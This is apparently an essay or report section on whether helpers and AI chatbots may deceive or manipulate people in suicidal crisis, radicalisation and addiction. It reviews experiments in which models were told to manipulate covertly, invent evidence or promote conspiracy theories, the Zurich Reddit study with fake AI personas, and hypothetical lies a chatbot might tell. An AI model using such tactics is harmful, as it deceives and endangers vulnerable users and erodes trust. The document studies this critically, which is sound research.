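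Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argue that persuasion becomes manipulation when the doctor stops trying to convince the patient in good faith and starts to engineer agreement by pressing on the patient's weak spots. Pressure that exploits the patient's dependence is manipulation even if the doctor does not notice it. The General Medical Council forbids doctors to put pressure on patients to accept their advice, but subtle pressure, such as a sigh, goes unrecorded. It is probably the most common form of manipulation in medicine, and no code approves of it. A doctor can relieve some of the pressure by telling the patient that refusing will not affect their care. Motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change, reduces the pressure further.

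### What the surviving exceptions have in common

Clinicians do still have some formal permission to conceal things:

| Exception | What the clinician may hide | Who the patient is | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency withholding (AMA) | Medical information | Someone who cannot make an informed decision | Disclosure once the emergency is over |
| Therapeutic exception (Britain) | Information that would itself cause serious harm | Possibly a capable adult | Legal advice; no use of it to block a choice |
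| Covert medication (England) | A medicine in food or drink | An adult who lacks capacity and refuses | Meeting, written plan, regular review |
| Placebo with general consent (AMA) | When the patient takes it | A patient who has agreed | Explanation and consent beforehand |

These permissions follow a pattern, though none fits it completely. The patient usually either cannot make the decision or has agreed to the concealment. The clinician can examine the particular patient and ask why they refuse or what they would want to know. Honest methods have failed or would do serious harm. Someone else takes part in the decision if there is time, others can check a record of it later, and the concealment has an end. *Re A* shows why the end matters, since a court, a hospital and a care home all found it easier to start a deception than to stop one.

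A defender of exceptions could object that codes show only what professions are willing to put in writing. Care staff evidently tell more comforting lies than any code endorses, and some of those lies may be kind. The objection is fair for dementia, where there is little evidence either way. It is less persuasive for placebos and therapeutic privilege, because in both cases clinicians were confident that patients needed the deception, and later research gave them reason to doubt it.

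None of these exceptions allows a clinician to invent facts to change the mind of a capable adult in crisis. English law presumes that adults have the capacity to decide for themselves, and an unwise decision does not rebut that presumption. Severe distress can temporarily remove that capacity. If an assessment showed that the woman who plans to die before daylight had lost capacity, clinicians could act in her best interests, though they would still have to look for the least restrictive way to keep her safe. But depression can distort a person's reasoning, as Cholbi's argument requires, without removing legal capacity. Cholbi would therefore allow others to stop many people whom clinicians may not deceive.

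Clinicians may sometimes use force on patients instead of deceiving them. English mental health law allows professionals to detain some people who have a mental disorder and are a danger to themselves, even if they have capacity. The hospital must then tell them which power it is using and how they can challenge it. Some crisis lines come closest to permitted deceit by not telling callers that responders are on their way, but the written rules don't address this practice.

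## Whether manipulation persuades better than honesty

The rules for crisis lines and clinicians show what experienced helpers permit, but not how much persuasive force a helper loses by staying honest. Experiments with AI can measure this more directly, because researchers can give one model different instructions and let thousands of people talk to it. These experiments give less support than one might expect to the idea that a model wins over more people when it is free to lie to them and frighten them, but none of them tested this on people in crisis.

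### What a fair test needs

A fair test would measure both how much better manipulation works than honest persuasion and how much harm it does:

- Researchers give the same model the same goal in two conditions. They tell it to persuade honestly in one and to use any means in the other, and check that it did as instructed.
- They measure what people do as well as what people say they believe.
- They contact the participants again weeks or months later.
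- They tell some of the deceived participants about the deceit and measure how they react.

Some studies don't include an honest persuader for comparison. For example, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared manipulative AI agents with a neutral one among 233 people. Such a comparison can show that AI influences people, but an honest advocate might have influenced them just as much.

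Changes of opinion also predict behaviour poorly. In two experiments with 14,779 people, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI could raise the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. A tactic that gets the woman to say she feels better might therefore do little to keep her safe.

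### Google DeepMind's study

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants learned about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Others talked to the same model with the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive them. The rest read cards that argued for one side.

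Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. They then chose whether to take steps they believed were real, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their payment to try the supplement. The table compares the two groups that talked to the model. The first figure in each cell is for the model told to manipulate, and the second for the model told not to deceive. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

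| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 49% v 46% | 65% v 62% | 55% v 41%* |
| Moved much further towards the side they already favoured | 56% v 55% | 49% v 42%* | 59% v 50%* |
| Signed the petition or asked to see an adviser | 40% v 39% | 20% v 19% | 21% v 21% |
| Gave up or risked money | 15% v 15% | 62% v 60% | 11% v 10% |

The instructions to manipulate made a significant difference in three of the twelve comparisons, all of them about opinions. They made no significant difference on any of the six measures of behaviour. On policy and investment, talking to the model at all mattered more than whether it had been told to manipulate. Only 31% of those who read the cards changed sides on policy, and only 35% did on investment.

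The health results are the study's best evidence that manipulation helps. But the restrained model may have done badly there for reasons other than its honesty. It persuaded no better than the cards, and on one measure it did worse. Participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other topics, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards made the conversation less engaging. If so, the model was less persuasive because of a kind of caution that a ban on manipulation does not require.

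The restrained model was not fully honest either, because it hid its goal and argued for only one side. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% when the researchers told it to manipulate. The study therefore compares more manipulation with less, and a model that openly stated its aim might have been more or less persuasive than both.

Similar results also don't prove that manipulation adds nothing. In the policy studies, 14.7% of people donated after talking to the manipulative model and 14.6% after talking to the restrained one. With about 1,200 people in each group, the true difference could be almost three percentage points in either direction. A difference that size hardly matters for a small donation, but it would matter a great deal if the outcome were survival.

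### Which tactics went with success

Akbulut and colleagues also used an AI model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning a group of people
- making users doubt the people and institutions around them
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics, but people were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations that contained them. People were more likely to change their beliefs when the model maligned a group or made them doubt the people around them.

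These correlations are weak evidence about cause and effect. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting it, which would make fear look less effective than it is. The AI judge also matched human labels only 57% of the time on a deliberately difficult set of borderline cases. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

Still, the results do not support the idea that a chatbot should press the woman on what her death would do to her sister. The tactics that were associated with success would be dangerous in a crisis, because they could reduce a person's trust in others when she might need to phone a relative or let in a paramedic.

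### Facts, falsehoods and persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, examined what makes conversational AI persuasive in general. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues and told the models to use one of several strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or giving many facts.

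Giving facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values did worse than that instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

An honest AI could use true facts to persuade, but the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. The researchers rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. A company that trains a model only to persuade may therefore make it less truthful without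 intending to.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. Across the whole project, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The fabrication test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But if these results are right, honesty makes a model somewhat less persuasive mainly when it has no more true claims to make.

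How soon that happens depends on whether the truth supports the model's conclusion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which telling a model to use only true claims cut its power to promote a conspiracy theory by roughly two thirds, but did not significantly reduce its power to argue against one. Even with permission to lie, the standard model seldom lied when arguing against a theory, presumably because true claims were enough. Similarly, a chatbot may find true reasons for the woman to wait until morning, but it cannot find a true reason for her to believe that her sister has written.

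### How honest AI compares with skilled people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) concluded that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) suggests that AI is now more persuasive than experts in text conversations. It compared AI with ordinary volunteers, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers, who tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people across four experiments.

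AI beat every group, by margins from 4.6 points against the debaters to 8.2 points against ordinary volunteers. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still about four points behind. AI was also better at changing behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

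Most of AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters.

The researchers did not compare an honest model with a lying one, and some of the models they used were much less accurate than others. But for the donations, they told the AI to give concrete facts about what a gift achieves, which an honest AI could also do. An AI that follows a ban on manipulation may therefore still persuade better than most people who are free to manipulate.

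Participants were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion. So a model gains little by replacing a true claim with a false one, and loses little unless someone checks. Listeners cannot be relied on to punish a dishonest AI, which is a reason to have a rule.

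Honest information can also pressure people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims may leave people unable to work out what matters most. An exhausted woman who is shown thirty-seven true claims in fifteen minutes at two in the morning might give in because agreeing is easier than reading on.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. Fading matters less if the aim is to get someone through one night than if it is to change a belief or habit permanently.

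### Eight weeks of covert argument

An AI system can also manipulate people by hiding that it is trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this outside a single laboratory-style conversation. They built their own chatbot, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

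For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was told to wait until the conversation touched on something like jobs or taxes, then slip in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each user's view.

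Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert argument had a detectable effect, but only about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

Four in ten users of the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw the argument more often but were no more persuaded, so a few sentences in passing may be a weak way to change someone's mind.

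The experiment compared open argument with hidden argument, not true claims with false ones, so the result of 21 points against 1 does not show that truthful claims persuade better. Hiding the aim may not have been the main reason the covert argument had so little effect. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had private instructions to favour social media. That chatbot moved opinion about five times as much as the covert argument about basic income, probably because everyone was already discussing the subject.

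The experiment therefore has little bearing on the invented email. The woman has raised the subject of her death herself, so the chatbot would not have to wait for a chance to bring it up, and the lie would be central to the conversation. The experiment is more relevant to proposals for an AI system to quietly steer someone away from a harmful belief or habit over several months. Raising the belief or habit openly would probably achieve more, if the person is willing to talk about it.

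### When people find out

Users noticed even this restrained attempt at covert persuasion. They were slightly more likely than people with the ordinary chatbot to think theirs was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not report trusting it less, and they used it about as much during the experiment. Mild manipulation may therefore lose a company some goodwill without driving many users away.

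An adviser's record can matter much more. In the final trial of one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants agreed 90% of the time with AI advisers that had always been right and 55% of the time with advisers that had been right only half the time. People may react differently to lies than to mistakes, but a chatbot caught lying could easily lose a similar amount of influence.

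Discovering the deception can also undo its effect. When Costello and colleagues told participants that a model had misled them and corrected its false claims, their belief in the conspiracy theory fell below its starting level. The correction included new arguments, so resentment at being deceived may not explain the whole drop. If something similar happened to the woman at noon, she might end up less hopeful about her sister than before the email.

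### Why a crisis might be different

Nearly all of these people were calm adults who had agreed to take part in a study about politics, money or consumer choices. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health among the areas they have not tested, and they acknowledge that researchers are not allowed to cause participants real harm. Nobody could ethically assign suicidal people at random to hear lies, so direct evidence about them may never exist.

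The experiments also compare averages, whereas most proposed exceptions would allow manipulation only after honesty had failed. None of the researchers tried manipulation on people whom an honest conversation had failed to persuade. Two methods can persuade the same share of people overall even if some people respond to only one of them, and defenders of an exception have in mind those who respond only to manipulation.

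There are good reasons to think a lie would have a bigger advantage in a crisis. In a political argument, a model can usually replace a false statistic with a true one that serves the same purpose, but there may be no true substitute for falsely telling someone in crisis that an estranged sister wants to meet. Long, factual arguments made AI so persuasive in the experiments, but someone whose thinking has narrowed to a single source of pain may take in very little of one. The lie also has to work for only a few hours, so it matters less that most persuasion fades.

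Other differences favour honesty. The woman knows her sister far better than most people know the economics of basic income, so she is more likely to notice a wrong detail. Many suicidal people have mixed feelings about dying, so a helper may not need to overturn a settled view. Crisis counsellors get better results with empathy and respect, which the political experiments were not designed to test. More guilt or fear could also make things worse for someone who already feels like a burden.

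Whether manipulation would work better or worse in a crisis than in these experiments therefore probably depends on the kind of manipulation. Pressure through fear and guilt would probably work less well than it did among calm volunteers. A believable lie about what a person cares about most could well work better than anything in the experiments, at least until the person tried to act on it. The woman might put off her plan when she reads the email, but she might also reply to her sister straight away and discover the lie.

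## Drawing people away from extremism

Suppose a nineteen-year-old man has spent the autumn asking a chatbot about a violent white nationalist group. At first he only wanted to know what it stood for. Now he repeats its claim that a secret elite is replacing people like him with immigrants, and a member he met online has invited him to a training weekend. The chatbot has argued with him but hasn't changed his mind. It could lie to him, for example by saying that the man who invited him is a police informant who has already sent three recruits to prison. Or the company could use an AI account that poses as a former member, befriends him and spends months talking him out of joining. Either deception might work, and if he joins, other people may die.

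In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack for extremist reasons. The police allege that he used AI in the possible planning, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Tell me how to make a bomb*.

### Why danger to others strengthens the case

Unlike the woman near suicide, the young man may be a danger to others, and he has no right to kill people, however carefully he has thought about it. So the argument for deceiving him doesn't depend on Cholbi's condition that something has distorted his reasoning. Police forces accept a version of this argument when they send undercover officers to befriend suspects.

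But the argument applies fully only if he is going to hurt somebody, and so far he has only received an invitation. Most people who sympathize with violent groups never attack anyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 users express such sympathy and 10 of them would eventually carry out an attack. A company's detection system flags 9 of the 10, but also 5% of the others, or about 500 people. If the company then lies to everyone flagged, fewer than 2% of them would ever have hurt anyone.

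A defender of exceptions can accept these figures and still want the lie. If it stopped even one of the nine, it might save several lives, in exchange for telling 500 people a false story about an informant. This is a stronger argument than any based on the young man's own good, but it depends on the lie doing little harm to the 500. Violent movements often tell recruits that governments, journalists and technology companies lie to them. A recruit who catches an AI company lying has evidence of this that he can show the rest of the group. An undercover officer's lies carry a similar risk, but the officer normally needs authorization, investigates particular suspects, and may have to defend the operation in court.

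### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

How much an honest chatbot could achieve depends partly on whether people like him respond to evidence. Many psychologists have doubted that they do, arguing that conspiracy theories satisfy needs for certainty, control or a sense of being special, so believers ignore facts that threaten them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this view with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024).

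Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. The AI summarized the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only participants who rated it at least 50. They randomly assigned some to three rounds of conversation in which the AI argued against the theory, and others to chat with it about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations lasted about eight minutes on average.

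In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory with the AI than among those who did not. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Each time, belief fell by about a fifth of its starting level. More than a quarter of those who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the others. The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return towards the old belief.

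The AI did this almost entirely with true claims. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from representative conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. A few participants named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and the AI did not significantly reduce their belief in it.

The published data contained errors, but the main finding looks sound. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* after the researchers reported that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, with slightly different samples of 748 and 1,346 people, and still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science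 flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

Later experiments tested which parts of the conversation reduce belief. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 participants. The AI still reduced belief when people knew that it was trying to change their minds, when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its answers short. It failed only when told to persuade without presenting counterevidence. This makes a ban on manipulation easier to defend, since it suggests that an AI can state its aim openly and lose little of its effectiveness.

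A disguise does not seem necessary either. The method worked on the original participants, who knew they were talking to an AI. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, it also worked on participants who thought the AI was human. This weakens the case for having an AI pose as a human friend just to deliver arguments, but it is less relevant to an AI that poses as a friend to offer company.

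Sometimes a chatbot has few facts to offer, because rumours spread after an attack long before anybody knows much about the attacker. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and another within days of the September 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. The AI reduced belief in people's own theories about these events by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, roughly half as much as in the original study. It also did better than a list of the known facts. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, it relied less on evidence and more on asking questions, recommending credible sources and pointing out how much was still unknown, all of which an honest chatbot can do.

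### When AI argues for the conspiracy

The same skill can also strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories. In four further experiments, Costello and colleagues had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The first three used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the average change in belief on the 100-point scale, followed by the share of the AI's checkable claims that were false.

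| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 (26.5% false) | −12.1 (11.8% false) |
| Standard, allowed to lie | +11.9 (22.8% false) | −12.9 (4.5% false) |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 (5.9% false) | −11.0 (4.0% false) |

Telling the AI to be accurate weakened its arguments for a theory, partly because it sometimes didn't argue for the theory at all. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory truthfully, it failed to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts.

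Arguments against a theory were almost as effective when restricted to the truth, so a chatbot probably loses little by being truthful when it disputes the young man's claim about a secret elite. The fourth experiment, which allowed newer models to invent evidence, supports this. Correcting the false claims afterwards did not weaken the effect of arguments against a theory, so that effect apparently did not depend on lies.

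However, a rule requiring only that each sentence be true would not prevent manipulation. Even when told to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories somewhat, partly by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Researchers call this paltering, and it fits the definition of manipulation because true statements can create a false belief. A chatbot could also palter against an extremist group, for example by describing its three worst members as if they were typical.

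Not all models refuse to mislead, so a company that wants its model to stay honest has to train it to do so. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it had been told to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theories as instructed, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in favour of them were false.

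### From volunteers to committed extremists

The people in these experiments had agreed to discuss their beliefs for money, and most of them probably had no contact with a violent group. Costello, Pennycook and Rand doubted whether their results would carry over to people who take part in conspiracy groups or events. Among participants who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell only about 6 points more than in the comparison group, less than half the average effect in the first experiment.

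Two other studies come closer to extremism. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 American election. Belief fell most among those who were most convinced at the start. Tailoring the argument to people's values worked no better than tailoring it to their evidence. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report that conversations with an AI reduced such beliefs among 1,224 people who held them. Participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them more favourably. This matters because antisemitic theories have motivated several mass shootings, but someone who endorses such a theory in a survey is still far from planning a shooting.

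Changing a belief may also do little to prevent violence. In the experiment after Kirk's murder, the AI had no effect on support for political violence. Support averaged only about 12 on a 100-point scale among people who had chatted about something unrelated, so there was little to reduce. The original study found no significant fall in people's intention to join a protest in support of their theory, but few had intended to join one before the conversation. Nobody has shown that these conversations would stop the young man from going to the training weekend.

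People often join violent groups for friendship, status, excitement or revenge, and pick up the ideology later. Some of their grievances are also true. If a recruit's father lost his job when a factory closed, fact-checking can't refute that, and an honest chatbot should admit it. The best it can do is dispute the group's account of who is to blame and discuss what else the recruit could do about it.

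#### Exit programmes

Exit programmes try to deal with the other reasons. They give people leaving violent movements a mentor, practical help with work, housing or safety, and often counselling. EXIT-Deutschland, which a former police officer and a former neo-Nazi leader founded in 2000, has reported that only about 3% of the people it helped went back. This figure is hard to interpret because clients come forward themselves, so many have already begun to leave, and because there is no comparable group that received no help.

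In one of the better studies, *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, Webber and colleagues (2018) compared former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka who went through a full rehabilitation programme with others who received a minimal version. Extremist attitudes fell more in the first group. But the government had not assigned them at random, the Tigers had just lost the war, and detainees had an obvious reason to give the answers their captors wanted. Participants elsewhere have concealed their views. Usman Khan, who murdered two people near London Bridge in 2019, had taken part in a deradicalization programme in prison and seemed to be doing well.

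#### Counter-messaging

Evidence about online counter-messaging is weaker still, because evaluators usually count clicks. In 2016 Google's Jigsaw unit and its partners tested the Redirect Method, which placed advertisements beside search results for Islamic State material that linked to videos undercutting the group's claims. The test reached about 320,000 people in eight weeks. The researchers could measure how long people watched but not whether anyone changed their mind.

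Carthy and colleagues (2020) reviewed 19 studies in *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*. They found that counter-narratives affected some risk factors, such as hostility to other groups, but had no clear effect on people's intention to act violently. Bélanger and colleagues (2020) found that counter-narratives reduced support for ISIS, but not among their target audience.

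According to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), online interventions can find people and make a first contact, but they rarely sustain the relationship that deradicalization requires. People at an early stage may be ambivalent, defensive or afraid of stigma, and the chance to engage them soon passes. GNET thinks AI chatbots could help fill this gap.

The best case for the false friend is that, if relationships matter more than arguments, an account posing as a former member might achieve what a fact-check cannot. But the same evidence shows that the young man also needs help a false friend cannot give, such as meeting him at a station, introducing him to people outside the group, or helping him find a flat. If he eventually asks to meet, he will learn that the one person who seemed to understand him did not exist.

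Real friendship has sometimes drawn people away from extremism. Derek Black, whose father founded the white nationalist website Stormfront, publicly left the movement in 2013, after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, had been inviting Black to Friday night dinners for about two years. Stevenson avoided politics at first and was tactful about what he hoped would happen, but he did not invent a past or pretend to like Black. This is only one case, and the young man's friends or family may have much less time.

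### False personas on Reddit

The closest real test of AI posing as a friend took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. Some accounts claimed personal experience that gave their arguments weight. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second AI model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told the AI in its instructions that the users had consented.

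Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. They also reported that no user had voiced suspicion that AI wrote the comments.

This doesn't prove that invented personas persuade, as defenders of exceptions might claim, because the researchers did not compare the personas with the same AI arguing honestly. Long, well-organized comments might have won as many deltas without a made-up story of rape. ChangeMyView also attracts people who have asked others to change their minds, which recruits to violent groups have not done.

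The deception came out because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it in March 2025, as they had planned. The moderators complained to the university and told users the following month. Many users were furious, especially about the invented abuse survivor. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish the results, so most of the knowledge that was supposed to justify the deception was lost.

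It also damaged the forum, although nobody has measured by how much. Real survivors who post there now face readers who wonder whether a machine wrote their stories. If AI companies used fake former extremists, people would have the same doubt about the real ones, whom exit programmes depend on.

The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that the subject was important and that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment. They may have been sincere, but Bok distrusted this kind of reasoning, and many of the people they deceived rejected it.

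### What OpenAI tells its models to do

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec covers the young man's situation. The model may not praise or aid extremist agendas that promote violence, and neither developers nor users can override this rule. If a user seems vulnerable to radicalization, the model should try to calm the situation, discourage involvement and, where relevant, explain that the ideology is harmful and widely discredited. It must do this in a "non-moralizing, non-lecturing manner".

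The rule allows many honest ways to dissuade someone from extremism, but OpenAI's own example uses few of them. A user writes that they have been considering joining ISIS because it says it defends traditions. In the approved reply, the model calls ISIS a terrorist organization, mentions its violence and the legal consequences of supporting it, and suggests talking to a trusted person or to mental health or crisis services. This is all true, but the user has probably heard it before, and the reply doesn't address the reason they gave.

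The research on conspiracy theories suggests a better answer. The model could ask which traditions the user wants to protect, then point out that ISIS blew up the shrine of the prophet Jonah in Mosul in 2014 and the city's medieval al-Nuri mosque in 2017. This gives specific evidence against the user's own claim without lecturing or lying.

OpenAI's guideline against becoming persistent or argumentative may discourage a model from continuing, but the rule on extremism ranks higher and should prevail when somebody is thinking of joining a violent group. A model that imitates the approved reply might still stop after one paragraph. Hardly anyone has checked what chatbots actually do in such conversations, although the Christchurch Call Foundation has now tested 11 of them for radicalization risk, as Jankowicz (2026) describes in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*

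With the young man, an honest chatbot could begin by asking what he hopes to find at the training weekend. It could agree that his town has lost jobs, then go through the evidence for the secret elite piece by piece. It could also tell him what real former members say about how such groups treat recruits, and offer to put him in touch with one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, to direct users to crisis support. ThroughLine is now developing a tool for referrals that would direct people with violent extremist tendencies to human and chatbot-based help, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026).

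He might refuse all of this and go anyway. The story about the informant might have kept him at home that weekend, since fear of prison can work when arguments fail. But he could easily repeat the story to the man who had invited him. If the group believed it, they might attack that man as an informer, and the chatbot's lie could get somebody killed.

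## Addiction and health habits

Suppose a 48-year-old man has tried to stop drinking six times in four years. Each time he lasts two or three weeks, then drinks again after a bad day at work or at a friend's birthday. He tells a chatbot about every attempt, and after the sixth he uploads a scan that shows early, reversible liver damage. The chatbot could exaggerate the danger by claiming that most people with his results die within two years. It could shame him by repeatedly bringing up the school play he missed because he was hung over. Or it could help his wife arrange a surprise meeting where the whole family confronts him. He wants to stop, so any of these might seem to serve his goal.

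### Time for another attempt

Unlike the woman near suicide, who may have only one night, the man can try again next month. Suppose, with invented figures, that each month of honest help gives him a 10% chance of stopping for good. His chance over a year is then 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. Suppose instead that the chatbot lies about the scan in the first month, which raises that month's chance to 15%. If he never finds out, his chance over the year is 73%. If the lie fails and he finds out, he may trust the chatbot so little that his chance in each later month drops to 5%, and his chance over the year is then 52%. On these figures, the lie improves his chance over the year only if the risk of discovery is below about 7%. He will probably discuss the scan with a doctor, who could expose the lie.

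Someone who has tried to quit six times and failed may be losing hope, or may have learned what makes him relapse. Waiting is also risky, since he could crash his car or lose his marriage in the meantime. A person who uses street opioids could die of an overdose on any day, so that case is much more like an emergency. Even then, a chatbot can do more than talk without manipulating anyone. It can help the person find a prescriber for methadone or buprenorphine, which greatly reduce deaths among people addicted to opioids while they take them.

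### How motivational interviewing works

Motivational interviewing began as a way to treat problem drinking. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 and went on to develop it with Stephen Rollnick. It assumes that most people with a harmful habit are ambivalent. The review *Behavior change* explains that such people often take well-meant advice as an attack on their freedom and then ignore it. The counsellor therefore tries to let the client make the case for change, usually in four stages:

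1. **Engaging.** The counsellor listens and reflects back what the person seems to mean.
2. **Focusing.** They agree on which change to talk about.
3. **Evoking.** The counsellor asks questions that invite "change talk", meaning statements in favour of change, and tries not to prompt "sustain talk", which favours carrying on as before.
4. **Planning.** When the person sounds ready, they work out what to do next.

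If the man says that drinking is the only thing that gets him to sleep, the counsellor should reply without correcting him, "It helps you sleep, and you've still tried six times to give it up. What keeps bringing you back to that?" When he mentions the school play, the counsellor asks what it was like to miss it, and later asks how important stopping is to him on a scale from 0 to 10. He says six. The counsellor asks "Why six and not two?" so that he will list his reasons for stopping, since he would answer "Why not ten?" with excuses. The counsellor then asks whether he would like to hear how alcohol affects sleep, tells him if he agrees, and asks what he thinks of it.

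Pressing people to plan a change before they are ready can backfire. *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (Miller and Rollnick, 2009) describes a trial with drug users in which the manual required therapists to end the single session with a plan, whether or not the client was ready. About two thirds of the clients were ready, and they abstained almost completely over the following year. Among the rest, commitment to change rose during the session but fell back to zero when the planning started. They kept using drugs often, though about half as much as before.

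### Whether it manipulates

The counsellor in this example is not neutral, and the question about six and two is designed to get a one-sided answer. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, an ethical analysis, discusses the objection that this is manipulation, because a counsellor who encourages only talk that favours one outcome may play down good reasons against it and keep the person from deciding properly.

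Miller and Rollnick reject the charge, arguing that the method cannot create motivation in someone who has none, and that it draws out the person's own arguments without imposing anyone else's. They also insist that the change must be in the person's interest. They would consider it unethical to use the method to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or get people to consent to research.

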